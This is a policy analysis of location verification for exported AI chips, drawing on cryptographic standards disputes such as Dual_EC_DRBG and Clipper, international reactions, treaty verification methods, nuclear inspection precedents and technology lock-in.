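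Some of the Chinese complaints may have been justified, but they probably didn't decide the result. WAPI would have had to triple its share of the vote to reach the two-thirds support that a draft needs.

China kept WAPI. The China National Body said in 2009 that 802.11i had security loopholes and would not become a Chinese national standard. In 2010 Apple received Chinese approval for an iPhone that supported WAPI. WAPI's encryption algorithm gained more acceptance abroad than the rest of the system. China renamed it SM4, and ISO/IEC added it to an international standard in 2021, after researchers around the world had studied it for 15 years.

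### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need a good source of random numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for turning a short random number into a long sequence that looked random. The NSA supplied it, and it became part of an ISO/IEC standard in 2005 and a NIST guideline in 2006.

#### How the suspected backdoor works

The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which are given in the standard, and a secret number, *s*, that changes every round. In simplified form, it outputs *sQ* and uses *sP* to compute the next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible.

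Whoever chose the points, however, could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could then multiply the generator's output by *d*:

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

An attacker can use the result to work out the next secret number, and with it every random number that follows. The real generator discards 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) possibilities, which takes a computer little time. The points look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know *d*.

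The standard included a way to choose *P* and *Q* that would prove nobody knew *d*. According to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), nobody seems to have used this method.

#### The warnings

People had noticed the danger before NIST published its guideline. In January 2005, two members of the American committee working on the generator applied for a patent describing such a backdoor and ways to prevent it, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Dual EC DRBG*. In early 2006, two independent studies found that the output was not quite random. At a conference in August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed how the backdoor could work.

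The generator was also far slower than its alternatives, but NIST included it anyway. Kostyuk and Landau report that the NSA said it needed approval for devices that already used the generator, and that users who worried about a backdoor could choose their own points. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it should have also checked whether the design made corruption possible.

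The generator's route to approval also reduced scrutiny. The NSA first took it to ANSI and ISO, where few academic cryptographers take part because ANSI membership is expensive and ISO admits only national bodies. NIST then relied on work from those committees. A chip verification standard that went through JTC 1 could also lack review by academic cryptographers unless national bodies recruited them.

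#### What it cost NIST

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* and other outlets, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its guideline. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) quotes NIST as citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

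The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible, and the leaked documents strongly suggest that the NSA created one. But the newspapers did not release all the files, and nobody has published the NSA's value of *d*, so there is no public proof. NIST could act without it because a random-number generator that people reasonably distrust has little use.

Few products depended entirely on Dual_EC_DRBG. Of 401 products and components that had passed testing against the guideline, 66 included it and only six had no alternative, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). But a software library from the security company RSA used it by default. Reuters later reported a secret $10 million deal between RSA and the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

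The damage to NIST's reputation was more serious. NIST's outside advisers concluded that it had trusted the NSA too much and lacked its own expertise, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, added that the editors had ignored or played down outside criticism, and that poor records made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

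NIST responded with several changes:

- It would name every co-author and identify every NSA contribution. The original guideline had mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements.
- It would publish all formal comments on a draft and answer each one publicly.
- It would accept an NSA algorithm only after public review and analysis.
- It would keep better records and hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

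Kelsey thought new procedures alone were "mostly" not enough to prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG, and that NIST's independence and expertise would matter more. Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST largely regained its position as a source of international encryption standards, partly because nobody else could replace it. NIST could also build on its success in choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) between 1997 and 2001, when it invited designs from around the world, let researchers attack them in public and selected one by two Belgians.

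### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, less than three months before the reports about encryption standards. The ciphers need very little computing power, so they suit cheap devices such as sensors. Kelsey's 2015 presentation mentions them as designs that NIST would encourage the NSA to take to conferences and standards organisations. US experts proposed adding both to an ISO/IEC standard for lightweight ciphers.

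Many delegates distrusted the proposal. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected the NSA of promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Some referred to Dual_EC_DRBG. Delegates also had a technical complaint. The original paper did not include the designers' own security analysis, and Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer on the Belgian delegation, said the designers would not properly explain some of their choices. One concern was the ciphers' safety margin against future attacks.

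In 2017 the designers published notes on their reasoning and said they had not hidden any weakness in the ciphers. They pointed to dozens of studies by outside researchers, none of which had broken a full version of either cipher. The NSA also agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. This did not satisfy enough delegates to save the project, which ended at a meeting in Wuhan, China, in April 2018.

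Later in 2018, ISO/IEC still published Simon and Speck in a different committee's series of standards for radio-frequency identification tags. Distrust also affected Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt data on inexpensive Android phones but dropped the idea that year after criticism.

The delegates could not show that the ciphers were weak, but rejecting them had little downside because the lightweight standard already contained two others. If the delegates had approved the ciphers and they had turned out to be weak, millions of devices could have been insecure for years.

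### Separating the causes

Several things went wrong in each case, so it is difficult to say how much each one mattered. The table separates them.

| Cause | Clipper | WAPI | Dual_EC_DRBG | Simon and Speck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the sponsor | Strong, since US agencies would hold the keys | Some, because of the closed process | Decisive after 2013 | Probably decisive |
| Secret design | Classified algorithm | Algorithm unpublished until 2006 | Published, but the choice of *P* and *Q* was unexplained | Published, but with too little explanation for many delegates |
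| Technical flaw | Yes, but probably not decisive | None that clearly decided the vote | Slightly predictable output and a possible backdoor | No full version broken |
| Rival already in use | Many other encryption products | 802.11i | Three other generators in the same guideline | Two other ciphers in the same standard |
| No benefit to the buyer | Same protection available without escrow | Little outside China | Slower than the alternatives | Some benefit on very cheap devices |

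All four proposals had rivals that did the same job. People could therefore reject them without giving up encryption, wireless security or random numbers.

### Do the same causes apply to chip location checks?

Distrust of the sponsor clearly applies to AI chip verification. The US government would be asking other countries to accept a check that serves American export policy, on chips from an American company that Chinese regulators have already questioned about possible backdoors. The case of Simon and Speck shows that such distrust can outlast the episode that caused it and extend to designs with no known weakness.

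Unlike those designs, a timing check lets a government that doubts the result put its own landmark server near a data centre and time the replies itself. This is close to Baker's idea of letting Turkey hold Turkish keys. The government would still depend partly on the United States, because it would need the chipmaker's certificate to know which chip had replied.

The location check's whole method could be public, including the message format, the timing rules and the test results. Only the chips' private keys would have to stay secret. Imitating the check would gain nothing, since a device without a certified key cannot pass as a genuine chip. Clipper's algorithm, by contrast, had to stay secret because a published version would have let people use the encryption without the escrow.

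Dual_EC_DRBG, however, was public too. Its weakness was that users had to take two values, *P* and *Q*, on trust. For a location check, the equivalents would include the maker's master key and the list of approved firmware. A standard should explain who chooses these values and let others inspect the firmware behind them. These safeguards should also apply by default, because the safer way of choosing *P* and *Q* was optional and apparently went unused.

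The Clipper chip's technical flaw is a useful warning for AI chip verification. The device kept working for its user while the government's access failed. A location check could fail in the same way if a smuggler extracted a chip's key. NIST estimated in 1994 that one version of the Clipper chip could resist specialised laboratories for one to four years if they spent $1 million to $4 million. If an AI chip's key were equally well protected and one attack worked on many chips, the attack could easily be profitable, since a thousand chips at $30,000 each would be worth $30 million. The NSA learned of Clipper's flaw because it gave an outsider a device and let him publish. Chipmakers could do the same before a committee adopts a standard.

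No rival standard for location checks is in wide use yet, so a new proposal would not have to displace one, as WAPI had to. This could change if Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became common first. Data centres might then be unwilling to replace it, even if AMD or a standards committee offered a better design.

Clipper is the closest match to AI chip verification in what it offered buyers, since both mainly serve the government. Companies fought Clipper even though the government offered easier exports to those that adopted it, so easier export licences may not be enough to compensate for a verification requirement. But the companies opposing Clipper could point to 143 foreign encryption products, and software made encryption easy to copy. A data centre that refuses American AI chips has far fewer alternatives, which makes a boycott less likely for now, even if buyers dislike the check just as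 much.

They would also be giving up less. Clipper gave the government a way to read private calls, and the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG could have exposed anything encrypted with its output. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, and its main proponents say they don't want kill switches. Buyers may still worry, as the commenters did in 1993, that the first requirement will lead to a harsher one. A political promise is weak protection against that, but a specification could limit landmark servers to one command, a request for a signed reply. The chipmaker could still add a shutdown command in a later firmware update, so buyers would need to be able to inspect updates before installing them.

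## Would China and other countries accept a common standard?

China would probably reject a location check that depended on American keys and landmark servers. Its officials have asked whether Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, and they object to US rules that apply in other countries. Governments that import American chips have more reason to accept the check if it gets them chips faster. A treaty between China and the United States would need different equipment that both countries could trust, even if one of them had built it.

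### China's objections

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, the US government had agreed to let sales resume. The regulator mentioned calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, so the idea behind the Chip Security Act was causing suspicion in China long before the bill neared a final vote. Nvidia denied the accusation, according to TRT World, and the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. But Chinese customers cannot verify Nvidia's denial, because they have no way to inspect the chip's full design.

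In 2026 Chinese officials objected mainly to the reach of US law. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called BIS's remote-access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A compulsory location check on a chip in Malaysia would invite the same complaint, because US law, not Malaysian law, would require the owner to verify the chip's location with an American server.

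China has also used export controls that follow goods across borders. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese export licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule a month later. Beijing therefore seems to object more to who runs such controls than to the controls themselves.

Guo also wants the United Nations to have a central role in discussions of AI rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Asked about Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported. China would probably be more willing to discuss a chip standard in JTC 1 or a UN agency, where it has a vote, than to adopt one that Pax Silica wrote.

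#### Can China do without American chips?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending US policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s because they have good enough alternatives, or because their government discouraged them from buying.

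Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Huawei Ascend chips. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could outperform Nvidia's leading 72-chip system, but would use about four times as much power. This approach is expensive, but a government that considers American chips a security risk might pay for it.

Chinese chips make little difference to US export enforcement, which deals with American products. They matter much more for an agreement to limit AI development. If Chinese companies trained their largest models on Huawei chips, a check built into Nvidia's chips would not cover that training.

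The Chip Security Act could also create a dispute over chips that China buys legally, because Nvidia might have to monitor licensed H200s in Chinese data centres. The bill's June text would allow audits instead of a timing check, but Beijing would then have to admit auditors applying American rules.

### What importing countries would want in return

The Gulf states have gone furthest in accepting American conditions. In May 2025, as part of a deal that included a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, including protections against chip diversion. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. Both had to meet strict security and reporting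 requirements. This is good evidence that a government will accept monitoring when it wants chips badly enough. But BIS can change its licensing rules at short notice, as it did in November 2026 for Malaysia and Singapore, among others, so governments may doubt how long such a bargain will last.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its own law to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Malaysian officials could ask for a chip's signed reply as evidence when enforcing this rule, without accepting that US law applies in Malaysia.

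Singapore has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take account of those that affect their business. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Prosecutors could use existing fraud law and did not need an export-control treaty.

India might want to inspect the technology first. Since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories. The government was worried mainly about Chinese cameras, but it could impose the same requirement on American location firmware.

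The European Union has already accepted the general bargain. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, it said it planned to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". In return, the United States would try to make AI chip exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement did not mention location checks, and the EU could try to keep its side of the bargain through audits or better customs work instead.

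#### Does data-localisation law stand in the way?

Data-localisation laws restrict sending certain data abroad or require companies to store it inside the country. Most cover personal data or data from sensitive sectors. India's central bank, for example, requires companies to store payment data in India. A check that only verifies a chip's location should rarely break such laws, because the chip's reply contains no customer data.

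A broader monitoring tool could cause more trouble, because records of how heavily a data centre uses its chips, or when it replaces them, may reveal business secrets even if they contain no personal data. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European law. If Nvidia collected detailed records from a data centre in Frankfurt for audits by the Commerce Department, European lawyers would want to know what they contained.

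Local landmark servers would reduce the problem. A German agency could use its own server to time the chip and tell BIS only that the chip had passed. BIS would then have to trust the agency, which is much easier with an ally than with a rival.

### An export check is not a treaty check

Under export controls, the supplier's government writes the rule and trusts its own company's cryptographic keys. The buyer has to accept this or go without the chips. In an agreement between rivals, neither side can rely on the other's word, and each has its own chips to account for.

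| | Export enforcement | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the chip gone to a prohibited country? | Are both sides keeping within agreed limits on AI? |
| Likely cheaters | Smugglers and careless resellers | Governments with chip laboratories and intelligence agencies |
| Chips covered | Exported American chips | Both sides' chips, including those at home |
| Control of keys | The chipmaker | Neither side alone |
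| Secrets at risk | Inventories and approximate locations | AI models, training data and code |
| Cost of missing a violation | Some chips reach the wrong buyer | One side gains a secret lead |

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. China would have to trust reports from Nvidia chips in Texas, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei chips in Guizhou. Either government could order its own company to falsify the reports. Attestation would not rule this out, because it shows only that the company's key signed a report.

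#### Open designs

Both sides would need to see the complete design of any device they relied on, including its circuits and firmware. Publishing the design of an entire AI chip would expose its maker's most valuable work, so the two governments would probably start with a small security processor. Open-source designs such as Caliptra could help, but an inspector would also have to confirm that the factory had followed the published design exactly.

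#### Joint inspection of samples

Each side could pick chips at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the design. Suppose a cheater needs at least 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster to be tampered with. Inspecting 60 randomly chosen chips would then give about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Inspection destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, 60 would cost $1.8 million, which a government could afford.

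A common standard only works if inspectors can recognise a tampered chip. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that a factory could weaken a random-number generator by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without changing the chip's visible layout. Researchers later found ways to detect such changes with an electron microscope, but an H100 has about 80 billion transistors to check.

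#### Split control of keys

If one government created a device's secret key, it could keep a copy and forge reports. The two sides could each supply a secret random number instead. The device would combine these numbers, *a* and *b*, into a key:

*k* = *a* ⊕ *b*

The symbol ⊕ means that the device compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Knowing only *a* reveals nothing about *k*, so neither government would know the key unless the device leaked it.

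Firmware updates could similarly require signatures from both governments. That would stop either government from secretly adding a shutdown command, but it would also let either one block an urgent security fix. If each government held two signing keys and a neutral body held a fifth, with any three enough to approve an update, neither government could block a fix alone. However, the neutral body could then side with one government to approve an update the other opposes.

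#### Protection of secrets

A developer will not hand its models to a rival's inspectors, so the equipment has to examine secret data and report only a conclusion. The inspector wants detailed evidence that the equipment is working properly, but the host wants as little information as possible to leave the building.

### How close are the treaty proposals?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how states could verify several possible AI agreements. They argue that an agreement's political feasibility may depend on whether states can verify it.

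*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully implemented it, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
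|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chip keeps of its own activity | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments, combined with reruns of declared work | Reruns probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
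| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin fairly soon. According to Baker and colleagues, it will probably be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody can reliably compare a scan of a finished chip with its design at the necessary scale. Researchers also need better tests for data and code that a developer has designed to fool a rerun.

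Taps and sensors separate from the chip have an important advantage over features inside it. Some versions could work with existing American or Chinese chips, so the United States would not need to rely on Huawei's root of trust, nor China on Nvidia's. But a device attached to a known chip cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. Finding hidden sites would depend on tracking the chip supply, intelligence and people willing to report them.

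#### Counting the hours that remain

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that it had not broken a limit on training. The data centre would record the work its chips did and let inspectors verify enough of it that the unverified time was too short for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, but present the views as their own.

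A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 6 million chip-days available over 60 days. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for at least 52% of the available chip-days to rule out such a run. If a developer had secretly reached 60% of maximum speed, the run would take only 1.9 million chip-days, and inspectors would have to account for 68%. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a cheater could achieve as an unsolved problem.

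The margin also shrinks when a country has several data centres. A developer could split the run between two sites of this size, so inspectors would have to verify about 76% of the combined time at the lower speed. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

A simpler proposal is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything outside. The group could still be used to answer customers' questions, which requires sending little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires with chips outside the group. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not to the company's code.

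#### Two years, or much longer?

Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Their estimate is similar to the optimistic one that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported, but it covers only one design and excludes the time that two governments would need to agree on that design, inspect it and install it across hundreds of data centres. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first.

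They also doubt that current chips can resist a well-funded state, especially one trying to extract the private keys that location checks rely on. Physical inspections could replace some of the missing technology and start immediately, but only if governments admitted foreign inspectors.

### What nuclear inspectors have built

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses equipment inside facilities that belong to the governments it is checking. Its modern surveillance cameras sit in sealed housings and sign their images, so an operator cannot replace the footage without detection. When the IAEA shares instruments with a plant's operator or a regional authority, it needs its own way to confirm that nobody has altered the data between the sensor and the inspector, a check that nuclear specialists call authentication.

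A host government worries that the inspector's instrument might collect secrets, and checking for this is called certification. A verification device for AI chips would need to pass both this test and the inspector's.

The IAEA's experience also shows two limits. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The cameras had worked, but the IAEA had no power to make Iran keep them running.

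#### The UK-Norway device

Inspecting nuclear warheads is a closer comparison, because the object itself is secret. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on ways for a country without nuclear weapons to help verify that another country had dismantled some of its warheads. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a fictional nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's material.

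The two countries jointly designed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but displays only a simple result. A detector recorded the object's gamma rays, electronics compared them with an agreed criterion, and a green or red light showed whether the object had passed. The inspectors never saw the measurements, which could have revealed details of a real weapon.

The partners built working prototypes, but authentication remained difficult. After either the host or the inspector had been alone with a device, the other could not be sure that it was still the one they had designed together. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector randomly choose which to use and which to take home and examine. A green light also showed only that an object met the criterion, so someone still had to establish that it was a weapon.

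Britain and Norway are allies, so the project did not test whether enemies would cooperate. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. Russian scientists later demonstrated a device that could confirm that weapons-grade plutonium was present without revealing further details, but the three parties never put an inspection system into use.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a different approach, an information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II computer. Engineers designed the processor in the 1970s, long before anyone would have thought to hide a backdoor in it for weapons inspections. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for both sides to study in detail.

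This is a strong argument for keeping the trusted part of an AI verification system as simple as possible. A power meter could be nearly as simple as the Princeton device, but a network tap would have to be more complex because it must keep up with the enormous flow of data between AI chips.

### What did the United States and China agree in 2026?

In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Separate meetings make diplomatic sense, but they could leave chip verification without an obvious place on either agenda.

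Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and neither quoted passage mentions verification. In mid-November, VOA reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating.

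Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

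Chip verification would be of little use for this promise, because a chip might be able to prove which program it ran, but not whether an officer had thought about the result before ordering an attack.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

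The reported agreements contain nothing on verifying chips, but the incident channel could still be useful for verification later. If a monitored data centre stopped sending reports, the other government would need a quick way to ask whether the cause was a power cut or a violation.

### One standard, two standards or mutual recognition?

A single standard could cover message formats and test methods while each country kept its own keys. Electronic passports work this way. The United States and China follow the same international specification, each signs its own citizens' passports, and border officers abroad can check the signatures. China voted for TPM 2.0 after the Trusted Computing Group added Chinese algorithms, which suggests that China might support a similar arrangement for chips.

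But passports are an easier case. A border officer usually trusts a foreign government to say who its citizens are, but a treaty inspector would suspect that government of lying about its own data centres. A common format would let an American computer read a Chinese chip's report, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe the report.

Two rival standards are more likely if the checks are still used mainly to enforce export controls. China kept WAPI, its own wireless security standard, after losing the international vote on it, and it has its own security chip for computers. Chinese companies are also building AI chips and have no reason to install an American check in them. The US could tolerate this split, since it doesn't need checks on Chinese chips to find out whether Nvidia's have been smuggled. Countries such as Malaysia and the UAE would bear the cost, because their data centres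 might have to run both systems.

With mutual recognition, the two sides would accept different methods as equally good evidence. The Common Criteria arrangement is a discouraging example because China and Russia stayed out of it. Arms control offers a better example. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side the checks its particular suspicions required. American inspectors used an X-ray scanner to check large containers leaving a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah without a scanner.

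The United States might rely on power meters and inspections at a Huawei data centre, while China might ask for network taps on Nvidia chips. Allowing different methods seems the most realistic basis for an agreement in the next few years, because neither country would have to replace its chips or adopt the other's root of trust. Negotiators would still have to decide how much evidence each method provides, and they would need trials in which both sides tried to cheat.

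## Which technical choices could become hard to change, and how can that be avoided?

Export enforcement will probably begin years before any agreement between rival states. The keys, servers and software that companies install for enforcement could still be running when negotiators want something different. Economists call such a choice locked in if it persists because switching costs too much, even though a better option exists.

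### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The best-known model of lock-in comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In this model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses one when its old equipment wears out. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users gain experience and makers improve the product.

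Suppose the technologies are two designs for a location check, A and B. Half of all data centres initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a design's value. A data centre that started out preferring B will still choose A if

8 + 0.1 × *n*<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.1 × *n*<sub>B</sub>

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of adopters each design already has. The condition holds when A leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. B could win in the same way.

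Until one design gets that far ahead, the gap between the two designs grows and shrinks at random. On average it takes 441 adopters (21 × 21) for either design to lead by 21, and chance decides which one does. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, compares this to drivers choosing a side of the road on an island where cars have just arrived. Once enough of them happen to drive on the left, everyone else has to do the same, and an event as small as a dog running into the road could have decided which side it was.

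Changing course takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. A data centre that prefers B gives up a value of only 1 by choosing it when A leads by 30, so a small subsidy could be enough to change its choice, but it gives up 8 when A leads by 100. A regulator that wants to keep both designs in use therefore has to act early, when it knows least about them.

The model leaves out ownership and expectations, which both matter for chips. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, whereas Nvidia owns Fleet Intelligence and can give it away to attract users. His buyers consider only past adoption, but a data centre would try to guess which tool the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept. Arthur found in his 1989 article that expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. A hint from BIS that it preferred one tool might influence later buyers as much as the choices of the first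 20 customers.

### Are lasting inferior standards rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, argue that economists have been too quick to see lock-in as a failure. They distinguish three situations:

- A choice persists, but it was as good as any other.
- A choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- A choice persists even though people could have known about a better one and switched at a reasonable cost.

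Only the last is a mistake that better policy could have prevented, and Liebowitz and Margolis find no convincing case of it in private markets. The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. Supporters of a rival layout from the 1930s claimed that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days. If that were true, employers would have had a strong reason to retrain their typists. A US government test in 1956 found no such advantage.

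This is a useful warning against giving up too much for flexibility. A slightly clumsy message format for location checks may never be worth replacing. But markets correct bad standards because someone can profit from a better one, and that incentive is weak here. The regulator gets most of the benefit of a location check, and a data centre can't switch to a better one until BIS accepts it. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings.

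### Export-grade encryption

In the closest historical case, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Web browsers for foreign customers typically used 40-bit keys to encrypt data and 512-bit keys to set up the connection. American websites wanted to serve those customers, so the designers of the web's encryption protocol included the weak "export-grade" options alongside the strong ones.

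The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. A 2006 version of the protocol dropped the export options, but servers kept supporting older versions so that old browsers could connect. By 2015, computers had become fast enough to break the weak keys cheaply. That March, researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker trick some modern browsers and servers into using an export-grade key. In May, another group announced Logjam, which exploited a different export-grade option.

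Internet scans showed that many websites still supported the old options. When the researchers announced FREAK, 36.7% of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 9.6% of the million most popular domains. Logjam affected 8.4% of the top million. The websites of the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA) were vulnerable to FREAK, although the US government had meant the weak keys for foreigners.

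Hardly anyone gained from keeping these weak encryption options. They survived because a server's owner noticed no harm from leaving them on and risked losing a few customers by turning them off. Many owners probably didn't know the options were there. This lock-in looks like the avoidable kind, since removing the options usually took a small change to a server's settings. The case doesn't refute Liebowitz and Margolis, because a government rule created the weak options and better encryption was already widely used alongside them.

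A location check could leave a similar weakness behind. If BIS let older chips use a weaker signature for a few years, verifiers might still accept that signature long after the last of those chips had been scrapped.

### Choices that could be hard to reverse

#### Who holds the keys

An independent body could add its own certificate for a chip's key after the sale, without touching the hardware. But to know that the key was in a genuine chip, it would have to trust the maker's certificate or examine the chip.

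It would be harder to change who approves firmware. A chip usually checks each update against a public key that the maker fixed in the hardware for the life of the chip. Large cloud companies commonly write off their servers over five or six years, and the chips may run for longer after a resale. A government that wants a say over updates therefore has to ask for it before production starts.

The chipmaker gains most from keeping the current arrangement, because every other verifier depends on the company. The chipmaker's government also gains, because it can order the company to cooperate.

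#### Who runs the landmark servers

The servers that time a chip's replies would be fairly easy to replace, and a new operator could probably set up a network within a year or two. The records of who has held each chip would be harder to move. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. This would stop owners from blaming one another for a missing chip. But after five years, that organisation would have the only complete history of who had held which chips, and a successor could not start without it.

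The operator would gain fees and information. If Nvidia ran the servers for the whole industry, it would learn where AMD's customers kept their chips. Foreign governments might want their own operators. The June text of the Chip Security Act, in Huizenga's amendment, requires the Commerce Department to propose flexible approaches for countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. The department could therefore allow local operators from the start.

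#### One company's software as the reference

BIS auditors may get used to Fleet Intelligence and begin to judge other tools by how closely they resemble it. Rivals can copy its open-source program, but not Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia says the service monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but provides attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If auditors treated Fleet Intelligence as the reference, H100 owners would need a different check.

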